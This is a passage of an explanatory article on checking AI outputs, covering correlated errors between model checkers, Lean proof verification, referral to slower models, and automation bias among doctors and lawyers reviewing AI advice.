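### Checking by a second model

A second model can review the answer instead. How much this helps depends on whether it misses the same errors:

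remaining error rate = original error rate × share of errors the checker misses

Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. If a checker misses 10 of those errors, the remaining error rate is 1 percent. If the checker instead misses 60 because it would make the same errors itself, the rate is 6 percent.

The gap widens with more checkers. Adding a second checker that independently misses a tenth of errors would cut the 10 left by the first independent checker to 1, but adding a second copy of the checker with shared blind spots would leave all 60 of its missed errors. Checkers also raise false alarms. One that rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct answers creates 45 extra cases for someone to sort out.

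*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

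These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they leave out questions that only one of the two models gets wrong. A checker that answers each question itself might also fail on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. It would then miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the first model's errors, and an original error rate of 10 percent would fall to 3 percent.

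Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the best available model as a checker may therefore get a less independent check than a weaker model would provide. Some of this similarity could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that give the same correct answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

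Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades others. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

A committee of different models has the same problem. If models that are each right 80 percent of the time made independent errors, a large enough majority would almost never be wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives the error that remains, however many models vote, when some common factor links their errors:

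remaining error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √*ρ*)

Here *p* is each model's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between models, and Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.5, the remaining error is about 12 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single model. For most of the correlations measured between open models from different families, between 21 and 90 percent of a single model's error would remain.

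*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. Shared influences that only add noise slow the vote's convergence on the right answer but don't prevent it. The error rate has a permanent floor only if there are cases that most of the committee gets wrong together, such as lure questions that most models get wrong. The floor equals the share of such cases.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The difference may be exaggerated. If an error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, two forecasters who always say 50 percent will have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors are the same on every question. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than these questions.

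### Checks that do not share the model's habits

The result of a calculation does not depend on which answers are common in text. If a model outputs 10 cents as the price of the ball, a one-line program can check the total and reject the answer, however confident or fluent the wording. A program given the right three percentages will also apply Bayes' rule to the disease test correctly every time.

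Lean applies the same kind of check to mathematical proofs. It is a programming language in which people or models can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. A model can make many mistakes while searching for a proof, but the kernel will reject any faulty argument it submits.

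The largest demonstration so far is Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which takes up about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete version in the proof-checking language Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the 43.1 million lines.

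The work also exposed problems in the human proof. Most were small, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes an issue in a published argument for the theorem and uses a different argument.

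Readers can trust this proof without reading its 43 million lines or trusting the agents that wrote them. They do need to trust Lean's kernel and check that the final theorem and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Lean can't check the intended meaning, because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with a basic theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set (such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) reaches a maximum on that set. A faithful Lean version must assume that the set is not empty and conclude that it contains some *x* for which *f*(*x*) is at least as large as *f*(*y*) for every *y* in the set. Without the assumption, the statement is false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof and someone would probably notice the mistake.

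Swapping two phrases is more dangerous. The statement "for every *y* there is some *x* for which *f*(*x*) is at least as large as *f*(*y*)" looks almost identical to the original, but it is trivially true, since *x* can be *y*. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader could believe the original theorem had been verified. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other errors in translating into Lean, such as adding conditions, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. It treats a Lean proof as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original claim.

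A proof checker can miss attribute substitution in the same way. Suppose a model misreads the bat-and-ball problem and asks Lean to prove that if the bat costs 100 cents and the two together cost 110, the ball costs 10. Lean will accept the proof because the statement is true, but the problem says that the bat costs 100 cents *more than* the ball. A program that calculates 110 − 100 would also run without an error. These tools catch errors made after a model has translated the question into a proof statement or code, but many intuitive errors happen during the translation.

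### Passing doubtful cases to a slower model

Running every check on every case would give up the speed that makes fast models attractive. A common compromise is to let a fast model answer first and pass the case to a slower model only when its confidence is below some threshold. The saving is easy to estimate:

average time = fast model's time + share of cases passed on × slow model's time

If the fast model takes 0.2 seconds per case and sends a tenth of cases to a slow model that takes 20 seconds, the average time is 2.2 seconds per case.

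Passing low-confidence answers to a slower model can correct errors among them, but it misses confident errors like Jev's on the edited conjunction problem. Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers has the same weakness. In the financial test, a system that passed on only the less consistent answers would still get about 6 percent of all cases wrong, even if the slower model made no mistakes.

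A threshold that works for one configuration can also fail in another. Althoubi found that when the smaller Qwen3 model gave an answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A developer who set a threshold with reasoning off and then turned reasoning on would pass on the wrong cases.

When tests show that a fast model fails on a certain type of question, such as those involving conjunctions, developers can also reduce the damage by sending every question of that type to a slower model, regardless of the fast model's confidence. To find unknown weaknesses, they can send the slower model a random sample of the fast model's confident answers. If 1 percent of confident answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error, but the slower model will miss it if it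 makes the same mistake.

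## Human supervision in medicine, law and other high-stakes work

When a model gives a confident wrong answer and no automatic check rejects it, a human reviewer is often the only protection left. But the reviewer may adopt the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation.

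### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice was real output from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got the answers wrong because the researchers had picked details that written sources seldom mention.

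In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 3 percent for those who could consult the model. The other three experiments also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy. Some earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
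|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups, people with AI were right 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. Only Study 2 measured confidence. With AI, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones.

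Payment helped a little. In Study 3 it cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and in all three experiments people with AI gave more correct answers when accuracy paid. They still did badly by the standard of the payment itself. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, the paid group with AI got 14 percent right and declined 7 percent, which leaves about 79 percent wrong:

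average earnings per question = 10 cents × (0.14 − 0.79) = −6.5 cents

The paid group without AI lost about 0.7 cents per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants could not have known that this tool was unreliable, and leading models often got most of these questions right when the researchers checked. Trusting an AI on film trivia may be a reasonable policy, even though it failed on six questions chosen to elicit wrong answers. The experiments do show that people had little defence when the policy failed. Nobody has tested whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

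### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

A reviewer who works with a model for months might learn when it fails. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this over a shorter period. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Some participants got a chatbot that had been right in every earlier conversation, and others got one that had always been wrong.

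When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the one experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI advisers 83 percent of the time and the human ones 65 percent.

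A working professional has far more than five conversations with a model, but many professionals don't get prompt feedback either. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not learn of the cancer for a year or two.

### Language models on clinical cases

Researchers have tested AI models for the errors that a reviewer would have to catch in medicine. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) wrote a short clinical case for each of ten biases, in two versions with the same medical facts. GPT-4 answered both versions while playing each of 500 imaginary clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases.

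GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 percent of its answers when the surgery was described by survival rates, but in only 12 percent when it was described by death rates. That 63-point gap compares with 34 points among physicians in earlier research. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when a case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26 percent of the time when the case opened with the patient's history of lung disease. It showed almost no base-rate neglect, however. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the surgery, and some of its biases ran opposite to people's.

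The 500 clinicians amount to repeated runs of the same ten cases, and both models are now several generations old. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* tested six models on a much larger set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, rewritten to include common clinical biases. GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Exam questions have a fixed right answer, which may make misleading details easier to resist than in an open request for advice.

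More recent models still perform poorly early in a case, when several diagnoses are possible. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, summarises a test by Rao and colleagues of 21 models on 29 cases. The models were very accurate on final diagnoses but poor at this earlier stage, which is also when a doctor has the least evidence for checking their advice.

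Users can be biased too, but in a test of eight older models they did not pass their particular bias on. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) measured nine biases after a user's message that expressed a bias, after a neutral message, and after no message. A user who showed anchoring, for example, did not make the model especially prone to anchoring. The biased message raised the average bias score in six of the eight models compared with no message, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But a neutral message raised it in seven, and in most models the score was slightly lower after the biased message than after the neutral one. The score also ignores the direction of a bias, so some of the increase may be bias of a kind that people don't have.

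### Doctors given faulty advice

Dratsch and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports, ran the clearest experiment on how experts respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

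| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns is larger than the harm from bad advice, because it also includes the benefit of good advice. The advice was also wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

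Another study in Sánchez's review includes the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The lack of a prompt was enough to lower detection, even though the AI had made no wrong recommendation.

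Language models mislead doctors in a similar way. In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent of each group did so. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases, and these physicians scored significantly lower than the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that all the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after such training, but it can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group for comparison.

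Some of the errors people make when they follow AI advice have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally.

### The Swedish mammography trial

By contrast, AI support improved screening in a large trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

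| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, after screening has missed them. The lower rate with AI could be due to chance, and the trial's claim is only that AI did not make the rate meaningfully higher.

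The detection percentages need care, because they depend on how many cancers screening finds as well as how many it misses:

detection rate = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The formula gives 6.4 ÷ 7.95, or 80.5 percent, with AI and 5.0 ÷ 6.76, or about 74 percent, without. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, rather than the 0.2 fewer that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have caught, and some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. However, the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, contained kind, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly found harmless cancers.

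The workflow differed from the experiments with faulty advice in several ways. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe it in their report on the first 80,000 women:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total.
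2. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI could also mark suspicious spots. Radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them.
3. Radiologists could send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.
4. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years.

This took 46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 in the standard group, a saving of 44 percent.

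A mark on an image is also easier to check than a diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this explains much of the contrast between screening and open-ended diagnosis, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. The idea is plausible but untested, and it can't fully explain the contrast, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study also had the image in front of them. Those suggestions, however, were overall ratings and did not point to a spot.

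The Swedish radiologists were not fully independent of the AI either. They saw its risk score from the start, even when they had not yet seen its marks, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment.

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the studies measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when the AI is wrong, while the Swedish trial averaged over all cases, including the many where it was right. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in the British study. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. Overall detection still improves if the AI raises detection of the other nine tenths by more than 3.6 points. AI can therefore cause automation bias and still improve average detection in the same clinic. The trial changed too many things at once to show which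 feature of the workflow mattered most.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a much easier check to make. Language models sometimes invent court cases that sound real, and lawyers keep citing them in filings, even though looking up the citation in a legal database would show in about a minute that the case doesn't exist.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database of court matters involving AI-invented material, records ten fabricated cases from ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, an early landmark from New York in June 2023. The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early June 2026 it held 1,545 cases, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). American Legal Blogger (2026) puts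 the total at 1,598 a few days later, with licensed attorneys involved in 496. Many of the rest involve people representing themselves, who have no professional reviewer.

The same growth has occurred in Canada. Law360 Canada (2026) found seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. These counts include only invented cases that somebody caught, so they don't measure how often lawyers who use AI make the mistake. Part of the rise may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

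Individual cases suggest that many reviewers failed to check at all, rather than checking badly. In *Garner v. Kadince*, decided in Utah in May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT to find authorities, one of which, *Royer v. Nelson*, did not exist. According to Charlotin's entry, neither of the responsible lawyers reviewed the petition before filing it, and the firm had no AI policy. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two.

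These lawyers never looked at the evidence, unlike the radiologists, who looked at it and were still swayed by the wrong suggestion. More warnings seem unlikely to fix this because, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out, the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

Courts have turned to penalizing lawyers over their use of AI. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of an attorney's false citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026, Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reported that a judge had removed lawyers on both sides. Marcoccia's experiments suggest that penalties will help somewhat. Requiring lawyers to check their citations may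 help more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule change in one American court system that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

Checking that a brief describes a case accurately is harder than checking that the case exists, because someone has to read the case rather than just search for it. Specialised legal AI tools look up real documents before answering, but their output still needs checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found these tools produced false material at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

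### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

A reviewer is worth having only if the pair does better than the machine alone. That depends on two rates, the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects (*c*) and the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes (*w*). If the AI alone is right with probability *a*:

accuracy of the pair = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

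A reviewer and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone when (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *w*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the reviewer can spoil up to 21 percent of its correct answers before the pair becomes less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 92 percent of the time, the limit is about 4 percent. With a more accurate AI, the reviewer therefore has to be more selective about changing its answers, and has fewer errors to learn from.

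GPT-4 did not clearly help physicians in the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with or without the model. Sánchez reports a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have written poor prompts or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks that found a modest improvement.

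In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone outperformed people. They showed losses on decision tasks but more promising results on tasks that involved creating something.

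In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. The trial can't show how radiologists with AI compare with AI alone, because no group of women had their images read only by AI.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools that help judges research the law, but not ordinarily a lawyer's chatbot. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone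 acts on it, with some exceptions.

The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest safeguard on this list. ChatGPT misled the physicians even though they had just taken a course on AI, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The rule for biometric matches is stronger because it requires a specific procedure.

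### Designs for supervision

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, in decisions about nutrition. They reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants disliked them most. Judging first can also backfire when the AI is right, because people may cling to their own answer. This is one possible explanation for Goh's result.

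In **independent second reading**, neither reader sees the other's verdict until both have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had judged it normal. Because the radiologists don't know the AI's result, they can't become less careful when it flags nothing, but they still do all their usual work. Replacing one of them with the AI would save time. In a simulation on British data, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that this cut reading time by 32 percent and increased the number of cancers detected by 17.7 percent. As with automatic verifiers, how much any second reader adds depends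 on whether it misses the same cases as the first.

**Referral of uncertain cases.** Most of the work saved in the Swedish trial came from giving a second radiologist only the riskiest tenth of examinations. As with referral to a slower model, this method misses confident errors. The threshold for referral can also need changing. When the British researchers ran their system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold.

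*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of warnings about particular AI answers. In the trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It may also overstate the benefit, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would make themselves.

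An organisation can plant known errors in the material a reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer catches, much as airport scanners sometimes project images of weapons into ordinary luggage. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has a catch rate of 80 percent, with a plausible range of about 67 to 89 percent. Immediately telling the reviewer about each miss provides the feedback that Jones's participants needed. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones and be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. Someone must also remove any that the reviewer misses before they reach a patient or a court.

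Even good reviewers can't see every failure when they work case by case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outside researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out either figure, so somebody has to compare the model's output with patients' outcomes.

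Supervising AI may also weaken the skills that supervision requires. In randomised trials, AI that highlights growths during a colonoscopy helped doctors find more of them. But Sánchez describes four Polish centres where experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced such a system and 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison covers only the three months before and the three months after, and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the decline. If the doctors did lose skill, reviewers will need regular practice without the AI to remain able to catch its mistakes.
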